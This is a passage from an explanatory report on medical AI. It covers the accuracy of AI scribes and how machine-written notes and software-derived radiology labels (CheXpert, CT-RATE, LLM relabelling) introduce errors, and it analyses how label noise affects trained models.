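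The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) covers a wider range of products. A provincial agency had tested each vendor's AI scribe on the same two simulated recordings before approving products for doctors to buy. Of the 20 approved products, nine invented content, such as a blood test that nobody had mentioned. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, and 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one test.

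These figures are shares of products, so little can be inferred from them about how often a scribe gets a drug wrong in daily use. Since every product processed the same recordings, a single unclear drug name could account for all 12 wrong drugs. The audit is stronger evidence of problems in how the agency chose the products. Accuracy counted for 4 percent of a vendor's score and presence in Ontario for 30 percent, and a vendor could be approved with a zero for accuracy.

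The responsible minister replied that doctors make the final decisions (CP24, 2026). But according to the auditor, the software did not require doctors to confirm that they had checked a note. Participants noted that the tools are changing quickly and that the findings apply to versions in use through the summer of 2025 (C.D. Howe Institute, 2026). Newer versions may well be better, but Fox and colleagues found wrong drugs and invented examinations in notes from the summer of 2026.

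### Do people write better notes?

Notes written by people have the same kinds of faults, such as the omissions on the Australian ward rounds and the unconfirmed examinations in the emergency visits. To show that AI scribes make records worse, a study has to compare their notes with human notes on the same consultations. Fox and colleagues, Taylor and the Auditor General of Ontario did not make this comparison. The physicians in California counted an omission whenever the draft lacked something they would have written themselves, but doctors may imagine a more complete note than they would have had time to write.

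The largest direct comparison of AI and human notes comes from the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals and clinics for US veterans. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes how Ashok Reddy and colleagues gave audio recordings of five standardised primary care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 human note-takers, including physicians, pharmacists and nurses. Thirty raters then scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. The human notes scored higher in all five cases, and the AI notes did worse on accuracy as well as thoroughness and organisation. epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026) reports a gap of up to 23 points on a 50-point scale.

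Raters often disagree when they use this scale. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study of emergency notes in which two ratings of the same note were almost unrelated. But random disagreement would tend to obscure a difference between people and software, and it is unlikely to favour people in all five cases.

The recordings may have made the gap unusually wide. NEJM Clinician notes that two of the visits included accented speech, one had background noise, and in another the patient and clinician wore masks. The scribes performed worst with the noise and the masks, according to The Hospitalist. The human note-takers also had an advantage over doctors in a clinic because they could concentrate on the recording without looking after a patient.

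*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a small trial in an outpatient clinic, compared AI notes with clinicians' own notes for the same appointments. The AI notes averaged 37.06 out of 40 and the clinicians' notes 34.6. The AI notes did better on thoroughness and organisation but slightly worse on accuracy. With only 18 pairs of notes, the accuracy difference could easily be due to chance. Clinicians at work probably leave out things they would include if they were writing from a recording, which would explain why the two studies disagree on thoroughness.

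One scribe company's own evaluation, which Fox and colleagues cite, found invented content in 31 percent of AI notes and 20 percent of physicians' notes for the same visits. Both figures depend on a single yes-or-no question, so the difference between them is more informative than either rate. The three comparisons together suggest that AI drafts contain more false statements than human notes, but the evidence on omissions is mixed.

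Better microphones or cameras might prevent some omissions. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe that could also use video of simulated medication histories got 46 of 2,160 details wrong, and only 10 of those were omissions. The other 36 were false entries, including one combination drug recorded as another.

### Machine-written notes as training data

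Once a doctor signs an AI scribe's draft, it joins the other notes in the record. Researchers who later extract those notes to train a model may see only the doctor's name, even if software wrote most of the words. Some hospitals could separate the software's words from the doctor's. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) reports that the record system's audit trail at the University of California, Irvine, preserved both the AI draft and the final version. Researchers could use that information only if their dataset included it.

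Scribe errors may be easier for a model to learn than human ones, because a product can make the same error in every clinic that uses it. Fox and colleagues found a cluster of 53 errors in which the note left out a diagnosis the clinician had stated aloud. All 53 came from one product and occurred with both of its note templates. If a hospital adopted that product, its notes could begin to omit diagnoses in a consistent pattern, and a model trained on them might learn that pattern as normal.

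The most alarming results come from an artificial setting. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) trained a language model on synthetic clinical notes, used it to write new notes, and trained the next model only on those. It repeated this for four generations, starting from the same original model each time. The notes became less varied and rare diseases disappeared from them, while the models grew more confident in their own text. But none of the models saw a human-written note during this training. An AI scribe in a clinic works from a new patient visit each time, and a doctor can correct its draft, so real records should deteriorate more slowly, if at all.

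*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) tests how machine-written text in patients' records affects the models that read it. The researchers inserted either AI-written chart summaries or copied human text, at the same lengths and positions, and had other models summarise the hospital stay. With the AI-written insertions, the summaries' accuracy scores were up to 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale. When an AI only rephrased the copied human text, a separate measure of summary quality barely changed, so the harm came from the content of the AI-written summaries, not their style.

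That experiment did not train any model on the notes, and the four-generation experiment did not use a real mixture of human and machine text. No published study appears to have measured how scribe-written notes in ordinary hospital records affect models trained on them. Researchers could measure this by training one copy of a model on notes from before a hospital adopted scribes and another on notes from after, then testing both on consultations for which they have recordings.

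## How reports and records become labels

Converting hundreds of thousands of radiology reports into labels by hand would be too expensive, so the teams behind the largest public datasets used software. *ChestX-ray8* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2017), from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), labelled 108,948 radiographs for eight diseases. The dataset later grew into ChestX-ray14. Researchers at Stanford and in Boston followed with CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. *RadAgent* (2026) describes CT-RATE, a dataset of chest CT scans from a single centre. According to *CT-AGRG* (2024), the CT-RATE labels come from RadBERT, a language model for radiology text.

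| Dataset | Source | Size | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | NIH Clinical Center, Maryland | 112,120 radiographs, 30,805 patients | 14, by rules |
| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital, California | 224,316 radiographs, 65,240 patients | 14, by rules |
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, Boston | 377,110 radiographs, 65,379 patients | 14, by rules |
| CT-RATE | A single centre | 25,692 CT scans, 21,304 patients | 18, by a language model |

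CheXpert is the name of both the Stanford dataset and the program that labelled it. Johnson and colleagues also used the program to label a dataset from Boston, so its mistakes can appear in either dataset.

### From a sentence to a label

The *CheXpert* program first searches a report for phrases from a list that radiologists compiled. For pneumothorax, the list includes the plural and the abbreviation "ptx".

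The program then classifies each mention of a finding as positive, negative or uncertain. It applies one set of rules for uncertainty, then one for negation, then a second for uncertainty. The first set has to catch phrases such as "cannot exclude pneumothorax", because a negation rule would otherwise match "exclude" and mark the pneumothorax as absent. The rules also use the grammar of the sentence, so one "no" can apply to every item in "no evidence of pulmonary edema, pleural effusions or pneumothorax". If no rule matches, the program counts the mention as positive.

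Finally, the program combines the mentions into one label. The label is positive if any mention is positive, uncertain if none is positive but at least one is doubtful, and negative if all are negative.

In one Stanford report, the radiologist described a "diffuse reticular pattern" that can occur with an atypical infection or with chronic scarring. The program marked lung opacity as positive and pneumonia as uncertain. It also marked fracture as positive because the report mentioned old rib fractures. That label is correct but unhelpful for training a model to find new fractures. The program left seven of the 14 labels blank because the report did not mention those findings.

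Blank and uncertain labels are both common. In the Boston data, the pneumothorax label is blank for about three-quarters of examinations because the software found no mention of the condition. Researchers usually treat a blank as "absent", so most negative labels for pneumothorax are based only on the lack of a mention. The Stanford training set has 4,576 examinations labelled positive for pneumonia and 15,658 labelled uncertain. Counting the uncertain ones as positive would raise the apparent prevalence of pneumonia from 2.4 to 10.8 percent.

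### How a denial becomes a diagnosis

Counting unmatched mentions as positive can produce false labels. The software labelled the sentence "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia" as pneumonia. The word "no" modifies "consolidation", and "pneumonia" comes later, after "to suggest". Presumably no denial rule covered that construction, so the program labelled the mention positive by default. Rafferty and Rajan reproduce a second Boston report with almost the same sentence and the same false label. Two radiologists looked at that image and saw no disease.

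Among the 687 Boston reports that a radiologist labelled by hand, 83 ruled out pneumonia, and the program recognised only 71 percent of them. It recognised 91 percent of the 179 that ruled out pneumothorax. Pneumonia may be harder because radiologists often mention it as a possible explanation for another finding.

The program also did worse on reports from Boston than on reports from Stanford, where its developers wrote the rules. Its F1 score for recognising doubt about pneumonia was 0.82 on the Stanford reports and 0.47 on the Boston ones. An F1 score combines sensitivity with the share of positive calls that are right, and 1 is perfect. Different people labelled the two sets of reports by hand, which may explain some of the drop, but the rules probably also fitted Stanford's phrasing better.

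The NIH team had no hand-labelled reports of its own to test against, so it used 2,435 reports from OpenI, a public collection from Indiana. About 90 percent of the labels its software assigned were correct, but for pneumonia only 66 percent were. The software also missed 60 percent of the masses, though the test included only 15.

### Missed, left out or misread

If the man's small pneumothorax is wrongly labeled "absent", the radiologist may have missed it, seen it but left it out of the report, or described it in a sentence that the software misclassified. Rereading the report would correct only the software's error.

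In *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports*, Olatunji, Yao and colleagues (2019) measured the difference between what radiologists see and what they report. One group of radiologists labelled 1,000 chest examinations from the images alone, and another group labelled the same examinations from the reports alone. The first group labelled 728 examinations abnormal and the second labelled 683, but only 489 were on both lists. In 239 cases only the image was labelled abnormal, and in 194 only the report was.

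The mismatch was worse for some individual findings. Radiologists saw an enlarged heart on 121 images, while the reports described one in 37 cases. Only about 13 patients were in both groups. Radiologists saw a medical device or other foreign object on 186 images, and the reports mentioned one in 81. Nearly all of those 81 were correct, so a report that mentions a device is good evidence that there is one, but the reports omitted too many devices to be reliable for ruling one out.

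Two radiologists reviewed some of the disagreements and found few outright errors. In the great majority, the original radiologist had reported only what mattered to the doctor who ordered the examination, leaving out catheters, surgical staples, unchanged findings and the worn spines of elderly patients. Olatunji and colleagues deliberately chose difficult examinations, most of them abnormal, so the 43 percent disagreement is not an estimate of the rate in an ordinary dataset. They state that software reading the reports captured 55.6 percent of what the image readers saw. That figure appears to come from multiplying two agreement scores, 0.67 and 0.83, rather than from comparing the software's labels with the images.

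*VisualCheXbert* also compares labels taken from images with labels taken from reports, using the 500 examinations in the Stanford test set. A panel saw an enlarged heart on 151 images, but a radiologist who read only the report's impression marked it as absent for 101 of them. Doctors in intensive care order repeated films, and the radiologist often doesn't mention an enlarged heart unless it has changed. In another case, the radiologist described the heart under findings but left it out of the impression.

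In 65 examinations, the report indicated fluid around the lungs but the panel saw none. The reporting radiologists had often seen earlier images and could write that the fluid had "decreased", while the panel had to judge a faint trace from a single examination. The panel may therefore have been wrong in some of these cases. But in at least one other examination, the report did not mention fluid that was visible on the image.

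### Two radiologists check the public labels

Rafferty and Rajan asked two radiologists to check labels in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. The sample had 120 images from each dataset, 20 for each of six labels. The radiologists looked at each image and either accepted the label or proposed another.

| Label | MIMIC-CXR, share accepted by each radiologist | CheXpert, share accepted by each radiologist |
|---|---|---|
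| No finding | 85 and 80 percent | 85 and 75 percent |
| Enlarged heart | 80 and 95 percent | 50 and 65 percent |
| Fluid around the lung | 55 and 70 percent | 70 and 65 percent |
| Pneumonia | 45 and 40 percent | 35 and 15 percent |
| Pneumothorax | 30 and 40 percent | 20 and 40 percent |
| Lung cancer | 15 and 30 percent | 30 and 40 percent |

Overall, the radiologists accepted 52 and 59 percent of the labels in MIMIC-CXR and about half of those in CheXpert. The lung cancer row is not an entirely fair test of the datasets, because neither has a label for lung cancer. Rafferty and Rajan used the broader label "lung lesion" instead, and not every lesion is a cancer.

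The audit tests whether a positive label can be trusted, but it reveals little about the overall error rate. Five-sixths of the sampled images had a positive label for some disease, while most labels in the full datasets are negative or blank, so the audit does not show that half of all the labels are wrong. The radiologists also disagreed with each other on about a fifth of the images, usually because one accepted the label and the other saw nothing abnormal or could not make out the finding.

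Even so, most of the rejected labels arose because the software turned an accurate statement in the report into a false label, not because the images were difficult. Rafferty and Rajan checked the original report whenever at least one radiologist had rejected a label. The report supported the rejection in 64 of 70 cases in CheXpert and 61 of 71 in MIMIC-CXR, although the categories listed for MIMIC-CXR add up to 74.

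Olatunji and colleagues found that most disagreements came from what radiologists leave out, which seems to contradict this result. Both can be true if most false "absent" labels come from findings nobody wrote down and most false "present" labels come from the software misreading the text, because the audit looked mostly at "present" labels.

A program that recognises 91 percent of denials can still produce many false positives, because denials are common. Among the Boston training reports, the labelling programs counted 42,335 that ruled out a pneumothorax and 9,317 that described one. If the program had turned 9 percent of the denials into positive labels, about 4,000 of the positives, or roughly 40 percent, would be false. The real number is probably lower, since some unrecognised denials would be labelled "uncertain" instead.

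### Do language models read reports better?

Newer labelling projects use language models, which can interpret a whole sentence without a rule for every construction. Cheng, Wen and Lu (2026), in *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports*, compared a small language model with a program based on keywords and simple rules. Both had to decide whether the same reports agreed with the same scores from an image classifier. After training on the task, the language model was right for 98.5 percent of the pairs, compared with 80.5 percent for the keyword program. Most of the difference came from items that depended on how the report worded a finding. Without that training, the language model did no better than chance. The correct answers came from a separate set of rules, so the test measured agreement with those rules, not medical accuracy.

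*Large Language Model–Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to read 24,434 reports from CT-RATE and assign all 18 labels again. The new labels matched 96.4 percent of the old ones, leaving about 15,800 disagreements. Nearly a third of these were about lymphadenopathy (enlarged lymph nodes). Radiologists checked a sample of the disagreements against the reports and agreed with GPT-5.4 in 91 of 99 cases about lymph nodes and 72 of 97 about other findings.

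Many of the disputed lymph node labels seem to come from an unclear definition. Some reports mentioned only small nodes a few millimetres across, and CT-RATE labelled them as positive anyway. Others used the abbreviation "LAP" or denied that any nodes were enlarged. The original labels were otherwise fairly good, so cleaning made a large difference to the lymph node label but only a small one to the average. On 100 randomly chosen reports, the original labels had an average F1 score of 93.8 percent, compared with 95.1 percent for GPT-5.4 and 96.0 percent for a majority vote of three language models.

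Accuracy can also look different depending on whether researchers count labels or reports. In *Large language model-based uncertainty-adjusted label extraction for artificial intelligence model development*, Kreutzer, Caselitz and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to label German reports on radiographs of the collarbone, elbow and thumb. It got 98.6 percent of 61,488 labels right. But each report had 25 to 29 labels, and only 71 to 86 percent of reports had every label right, depending on the body part and hospital. GPT-4o also missed much of the uncertainty in the reports. A manual check found uncertain wording in 238 reports, and the model flagged 147.

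A model that labels radiographs from their reports cannot recover what the radiologist left out. In *Discordance Analysis Between Automated Cardiothoracic Ratio Measurements and NLP-Extracted Cardiomegaly Labels*, Li, Dere and colleagues used software to measure the width of the heart relative to the chest on 246,904 radiographs. They called a heart enlarged if the ratio was above 0.55, which was the case on about 17 percent of the images. The rule-based CheXpert program labelled about a quarter of these hearts as enlarged, and a language model given the same reports labelled just over 40 percent. CheXpert had therefore missed some enlarged hearts that the reports described, but the language model still left more than half unlabelled. Some of those hearts may have been normal, because the measuring software makes mistakes and a radiologist may reasonably disagree about a heart just over the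 limit.

Radiologists who check a language model's labels against the images find many they can't fully accept. For *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease*, three radiologists assessed the suggested labels on each of 1,000 radiographs without seeing the reports. For 619 of the radiographs, at least two of the three did not fully agree with the labels. This 62 percent is not an error rate, because it includes answers of "agree mostly", and one doubtful label was enough to prevent full agreement. The team also chose images with at least one suggested abnormality, and 700 of them had two or more.

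### How the errors compound

In the invented hospital, the reports find 70 of the 100 pneumothoraces and describe 10 that are not there, and so far the software has copied them perfectly. Suppose instead that the software keeps 95 percent of the pneumothoraces in the reports and invents one in 2 percent of the reports that don't describe any. The labels then have these rates:

sensitivity = 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.02 = 67.1 percent

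false-positive rate = 0.011 × 0.95 + 0.989 × 0.02 = 3.0 percent

The table gives the average number of cases, which is why some entries are not whole numbers.

| | Reports | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothoraces found, out of 100 | 70 | 67.1 |
| False alarms, out of 900 | 10 | 27.3 |
| Wrong answers, out of 1,000 | 40 (4.0 percent) | 60.2 (6.0 percent) |
| Share of positives that are wrong | 12.5 percent | 28.9 percent |

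Tested against the reports, this software would be right 97.8 percent of the time, yet it more than doubles the share of positive labels that are wrong. Most of the harm comes from reports that it wrongly labels positive, because 920 reports do not describe a pneumothorax and only 80 do. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients had a pneumothorax, more than 80 percent of the positive labels would be wrong.

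The combined error rate is slightly lower than the sum of the two rates, because a few mistakes cancel out. The software sometimes drops a pneumothorax that the radiologist wrongly reported, or invents one for a patient whose pneumothorax the radiologist missed. The calculation also assumes that the software's mistakes are independent of the radiologist's. In practice, a radiologist is more likely to describe a faint pneumothorax in uncertain language, which software often misreads. Both kinds of mistake could then occur in the same faint cases.

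### Diagnosis codes

Many EHR datasets take their labels from diagnosis codes, the standard codes that hospitals attach to a visit, often for billing. A researcher might label every patient with a pneumonia code as "pneumonia present" and everyone else as "absent". This method doesn't require software to interpret text, but the codes can still be wrong. Doctors may not have recognised the disease, or staff may have coded only the main reason for the visit. A code can also record a suspected disease, so a patient scanned to rule out a blood clot may have the code for one.

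The absence of a code is often weaker evidence than its presence, as with smoking advice in doctors' records. The codes' accuracy depends on the disease, the hospital and the payment rules. A developer would need to check a sample of patients with and without the code, because checking only those with it would reveal false positives but not missed cases.

Codes can also lack the timing information a prediction model needs. If staff assign a pneumonia code after the patient leaves, it may show that the patient had pneumonia during the stay but not whether the illness began before or after the time of prediction.

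When doctors define a condition by a measurement, researchers can often label it from that measurement instead of from diagnosis codes. Labelling hypoglycaemia from glucose values, for example, would include episodes that nobody thought worth coding, though typing errors and missing readings would still make some labels wrong.

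## What wrong labels do to a trained model

Once software has read the invented hospital's reports, 6 percent of the labels are wrong. If there is a training ceiling, a model trained on those labels can be right about at most 94 percent of new patients. The mathematics of label noise can test this claim because it predicts what a model learns from a large set of labels when some are wrong.

### From disease to label

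Suppose 100 training images look almost identical, and 67 of them have the label "present". Under the usual training formula, a prediction of 0.67 fits these labels best overall. A model with enough data therefore learns how often each kind of image has a positive label, rather than memorising each image's label.

To relate that frequency to disease, let x be an image and η(x) the probability that a patient with that image has the disease. If the image is enough to tell whether the patient has the disease, η(x) is 1 or 0. Often, though, patients with and without the disease can have the same image, and η(x) is then between 0 and 1. In *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography*, published in September 2026, radiologists confirmed 3,573 abnormalities on CT and then looked for them on the same patients' chest radiographs. They could see only 1,981, or 55.4 percent.

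Let m be the share of diseased patients whose label wrongly says "absent", and f the share of healthy patients whose label wrongly says "present". An image can get a positive label in two ways. Either the patient has the disease and the label catches it, or the patient is healthy and the label is wrong. Adding the two probabilities gives:

probability of a positive label = η(x) × (1 − m) + (1 − η(x)) × f

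= f + (1 − m − f) × η(x)

The second line assumes that m and f are the same for every image. This is class-conditional noise, in which the chance of a wrong label depends only on whether the patient has the disease. A radiologist interrupted by phone calls at random moments would make such errors. Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, use the same equation but let both error rates vary from image to image (case-dependent noise).

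If the rates are constant, the equation describes a straight line that slopes upward as long as m and f add up to less than 1. An image with a higher probability of disease then also has a higher probability of a positive label. The noise narrows the model's outputs to the range from f to 1 − m but does not change the ranking of the images.

### How a model can beat its labels

In the invented hospital, the labels miss 32.9 percent of the pneumothoraces and are positive for 3.0 percent of the healthy patients, so m is 0.329 and f is 0.030. A careful enough reader could find every pneumothorax, so η is 1 for 100 of the radiographs and 0 for the other 900. If the errors are class-conditional, a model with enough training data will output 0.67 for every pneumothorax and 0.03 for every healthy patient. With a cut-off of 0.5, it classifies all 1,000 radiographs correctly, so the errors in about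 60 of every 1,000 training labels did not limit its accuracy to 94 percent.

Ambiguous images need one more step. If η is 0.6, the better answer is "present", because it will be right for 60 percent of such patients. But the probability of a positive label is only 0.41, so a model with a cut-off of 0.5 would answer "absent". The right cut-off is the label probability of an image with η of exactly 0.5:

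0.030 + 0.641 × 0.5 = 0.35

The table shows how each cut-off affects different images. The assumption of constant error rates fails in the last row, because radiologists miss this type of nodule 75 percent of the time.

| Image | η | Probability of a positive label | Answer with cut-off 0.50 | Answer with cut-off 0.35 | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear disease | 1 | 0.67 | Present | Present | Present |
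| Ambiguous shadow, disease more likely | 0.6 | 0.41 | Absent | Present | Present |
| Ambiguous shadow, disease less likely | 0.4 | 0.29 | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Clearly healthy | 0 | 0.03 | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Certain nodule of a type that labels usually miss | 1 | 0.25 | Absent | Absent | Present |

If the developer leaves the cut-off at 0.5, the model gives the worse answer for every ambiguous image with η between 0.50 and 0.73. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, cite a 1992 result by Lugosi that limits the damage. With unknown error rates, both below one half, the model's error rate on true answers is at most this many times the lowest possible one:

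1 + 2 × |m − f| / (1 − 2 × the larger of m and f)

For the invented hospital's labels, this comes to 2.75. The worst case is an image with η just under 0.73, for which "absent" is wrong 73 percent of the time and "present" would be wrong 27 percent. If the developer knows m and f, the penalty disappears, because the equation gives the right cut-off. The developer could also choose the cut-off using a small set of cases with reliable labels.

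### The theorem and its conditions

Cannings and colleagues prove a more general result, which doesn't require constant error rates. It has two conditions, which must hold for essentially every image except those with η of exactly 0.5, where either answer is equally good:

- m + f < 1
- (m − f) / [(2η − 1) × (1 − m − f)] < 1

The second condition limits how lopsided the errors can be, and it is strictest for ambiguous images, where 2η − 1 is close to zero. For an image that clearly shows disease, it simplifies to m < 0.5, so the labels for such images must be right more often than wrong. If both conditions hold, the more likely label is also more likely to be correct, and the usual cut-off of 0.5 works.

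The theorem also covers models that have not learned the labels perfectly. Call a model's excess error the difference between its error rate and the lowest possible one. Suppose m + f never exceeds some number s below 1, and the ratio in the second condition never exceeds some number a below 1. Then for any model:

excess error on true answers ≤ excess error on noisy labels / [(1 − s) × (1 − a)]

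As a suitable learning method gets more data, its excess error shrinks towards zero on noisy labels, and therefore on true answers too.

For the invented hospital, s is 0.359 and a is 0.466, so a model's excess error on true answers is at most 2.9 times its excess error on noisy labels. A perfect model would disagree with 6.0 percent of new labels. A model that disagreed with 8.0 percent would have an excess error of two percentage points on the labels, so it would be wrong about at most 5.8 percent of patients, which is slightly more accurate than the labels it learned from.

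The guarantee depends on the learning method. Cannings and colleagues simulated data in which 10 percent of cases were positive, as in the invented hospital, and flipped 30 percent of all the labels at random. Nearly four in five positive labels were then false. The best possible classifier has an error rate of 7.0 percent on these data. Two common methods, nearest neighbours (which classifies a case by a vote among the most similar training cases) and the support vector machine, approached that rate with enough training cases. A third method, linear discriminant analysis, stayed worse no matter how much data it had. It draws a straight boundary between the two groups, and the noise moved that boundary without changing its direction, so shifting the cut-off would have corrected the error.

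### The cost in extra data

Noise also makes learning slower. Suppose the noise is symmetric, meaning that labels are wrong at the same rate, ρ, for diseased and healthy patients. If ρ is 30 percent, an image with a 60 percent chance of a positive true label (η = 0.6) is labeled positive 54 percent of the time. The margin over 50 percent shrinks from 10 percentage points to 4, so a vote among similar images needs far more of them to pick the more likely true label.

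The results of Cannings and colleagues imply that, under some further smoothness conditions, nearest neighbours needs about 1/(1 − 2ρ)² times as much data to reach the same accuracy. That is 1.3 times as much with 6 percent of labels wrong, 6.25 times with 30 percent and 100 times with 45 percent. The invented hospital's errors are not symmetric, but the same reasoning suggests that it would need a little over twice as many radiographs to handle the ambiguous cases equally well. A project that collects labels by software can often get the extra data, since hospitals have far more unchecked reports than expert-checked ones. This is much harder for a rare disease with 50 known cases.

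The number of wrong labels doesn't determine how much harm they do, because some errors can make learning easier. Suppose 100 patients have the same ambiguous image, and 60 of them have the disease. A radiologist who writes "present" for all of them is wrong about 40, but a model learns the best answer faster from those labels than from the true ones, 40 of which are "absent". Cannings and colleagues prove that label noise can improve nearest-neighbour classifiers if the errors near the boundary between classes follow a similar pattern.

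### Mistakes that depend on the image

The ranking can be wrong if some kinds of disease are harder to see than others. The nodule in the last row of the earlier table is certainly present, but radiologists miss 75 percent of nodules of its type, perhaps because they lie behind the heart. Its label probability is therefore 0.25, so a well-trained model ranks it below the ambiguous shadow, which has a label probability of 0.41 but only a 60 percent chance of being disease.

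No single cut-off can fix this. To catch the nodule, the developer would have to lower the cut-off to 0.25, and the model would then flag ordinary images with only a 34 percent chance of disease. More data doesn't help either, because the model has already learned the label probabilities correctly. If radiologists never reported this type of nodule, its images would have no more positive labels than those of healthy patients, so no one could detect the problem from the labels.

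The invented hospital can show the same pattern without any change to its totals. Suppose 40 of the 100 pneumothoraces have only a thin rim of air, and all 30 missing from the reports are among them. The labels are then "present" for about a quarter of the thin rims and 95 percent of the larger pockets. A model with a cut-off of 0.5 learns to output "absent" for every thin rim, so it detects only the 60 larger pockets. Its sensitivity is 60 percent, lower than the labels' 67 percent, because the labels are correct for some of the thin rims.

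Yet that model is more accurate overall than its labels. It raises no false alarms, so it makes 40 mistakes in 1,000, compared with about 60 in the labels. A developer who looked only at accuracy could conclude that the model had improved on its labels without noticing that it missed small pneumothoraces. In this simplified hospital, a cut-off of 0.2 would detect every thin rim, because no ambiguous images get similar scores. Real datasets contain such images, so lowering the cut-off there would add false alarms.

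Real radiology labels probably contain both kinds of noise. The small pneumothoraces that radiologists missed at the two Dutch hospitals shared a pattern that a model could copy. When software misreads "no focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia", the error depends on the wording of the report and may have little to do with what the image shows. Enlarged hearts that go unmentioned on repeated intensive care films are harder to classify. Those films often show tubes and wires, so a model could learn that patients with tubes seldom have enlarged hearts.

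### Experiments with deliberately wrong labels

Modern image models are neural networks, which can memorise their training labels, including the wrong ones. Priebe and colleagues prove that some kinds of network can still reach the lowest possible error rate under symmetric noise, given unlimited data. With two possible answers, this holds as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. With ten, it holds as long as fewer than 90 percent are wrong, because the true answer remains the most common label. In experiments on handwritten digits and small photographs, accuracy fell very slowly until the noise approached that limit. The proof covers only networks that converge on the correct label probabilities, so it doesn't guarantee the same result for a hospital's model.

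In *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on about 90,000 training images of nine kinds of tissue from bowel cancer patients. They corrupted 20, 50 or 90 percent of the labels. For symmetric noise, they chose the wrong labels at random. For case-dependent noise, they based them on another network's confusions, so a mislabelled image usually received the name of a tissue it resembled.

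| Training labels | Best accuracy during training | Accuracy at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent noise, random | 94.4 percent | 84.0 percent |
| 20 percent noise, case-dependent | 93.3 percent | 86.0 percent |
| 50 percent noise, random | 93.8 percent | 52.3 percent |
| 50 percent noise, case-dependent | 76.6 percent | 56.5 percent |

These figures are for a standard network with no special protection against noise, scored against the correct labels. With random errors in about half its training labels, the network's best accuracy on the test images was nearly 94 percent, which is hard to reconcile with a general training ceiling. Case-dependent errors did much more damage at the same rate, as the theory predicts, but the network's best accuracy was still well above 50 percent.

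The last column shows the effect of memorisation. The network learned the general patterns first and then began to fit individual wrong labels, which undid much of its progress. Stopping training early prevented most of the drop in accuracy. With half the labels randomised, accuracy was still 93.0 percent when the team chose the stopping point using an equally noisy validation set. But no method the team tested worked with 90 percent noise.

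Label errors average out less in a smaller dataset. *Can Machine Learning Be Better than Biased Readers?* (2023) used 1,000 children's chest radiographs, half of them with pneumonia, and changed 5 to 25 percent of the labels. Depending on the type and amount of noise, the area under the curve (AUC) fell by 0 to 14 percentage points. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one. Penalising the network during training for giving different answers to altered versions of the same image recovered part of the loss.

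That experiment simulated readers who tended to over-call or under-call disease, but their mistakes were random within each group. The errors were therefore closer to class-conditional noise than to those of a reader who always misses the same kind of shadow. According to the paper, a bias shared by all the readers is "near impossible" to correct, because the model will reproduce it consistently.

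Wei and colleagues reviewed 60 papers on noisy labels in medicine and report that most experiments on the effects of label noise found substantial harm. A few found deep learning resilient to the noise, but did not test whether handling it would have improved the results. The disagreement is partly about what counts as success, because a model can lose accuracy to label noise and still be more accurate than its labels.

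### Noise-robust training on real medical labels

Researchers have developed many training methods that are supposed to tolerate wrong labels. Ma and colleagues tested ten of them on three datasets whose labels contain real mistakes. One was CheXpert, for which eight radiologists had independently labelled the test set.

By the end of training on CheXpert, eight of the ten methods did worse than ordinary training. Ordinary training reached 37.1 percent accuracy in choosing between five findings, and the best method, which penalizes wrong predictions less severely, reached 40.5 percent. On retinal photographs labelled by community health workers, none of the methods matched ordinary training's best accuracy of 61.5 percent, but the team's modification of one method reached 62.6 percent.

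Many methods for handling wrong labels assume that an image is mislabelled if the model gives its label a low probability. That works when the errors are random and the categories are about the same size. But a model that has been trained on few examples of a rare disease also gives correct labels for that disease a low probability. In a test on skin lesions, one method discarded every correctly labelled image of two of the rarer types early in training, and the model then failed to recognise any lesions of those types. A hospital that used such a method could discard the images it most needs the model to learn from.

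Ma and colleagues found that methods which succeed with artificial label errors often fail with real ones, but their low scores on CheXpert do not show how much the wrong labels reduced accuracy. They treated all uncertain labels as negative and removed training images with more than one finding, both of which could have made the task harder. They also had no corrected version of the training set, so they could not test how accurate the same network would have been with better labels.

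*Emerging technologies in thoracic surgery* describes a model trained on chest radiographs with CT-referenced annotations. The model reached an AUC of up to 0.91 and outperformed one trained on the report-derived labels of ChestX-ray14. This suggests that better labels helped, but the CT-referenced annotations also marked where the disease was, so the two sets of labels differed in more than accuracy.

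### A model trained on 2.4 million examinations

MAIRA-X, the report-drafting model from Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic, learned from far more routine data than any of these networks. *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) describes how it was developed with 2,427,411 Mayo Clinic examinations from 2007 to 2023. If random errors average out in large datasets, MAIRA-X should have had enough data for that to happen.

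Nine radiologists then compared its drafts with the original reports, without knowing which was which. Three of them reviewed each examination. The team started with 600 examinations, half chosen because they showed medical tubes or lines, and analysed the 561 with complete reviews.

| | MAIRA-X drafts | Original reports |
|---|---|---|
| Critical errors | 4.6 percent | 3.0 percent |
| Critical errors after senior radiologists' review | 3.1 percent | 1.2 percent |
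| At least one omission | 12.7 percent | 8.0 percent |
| At least one faulty sentence | 12.3 percent | 11.0 percent |
| Acceptable without changes | 79.3 percent | 84.6 percent |

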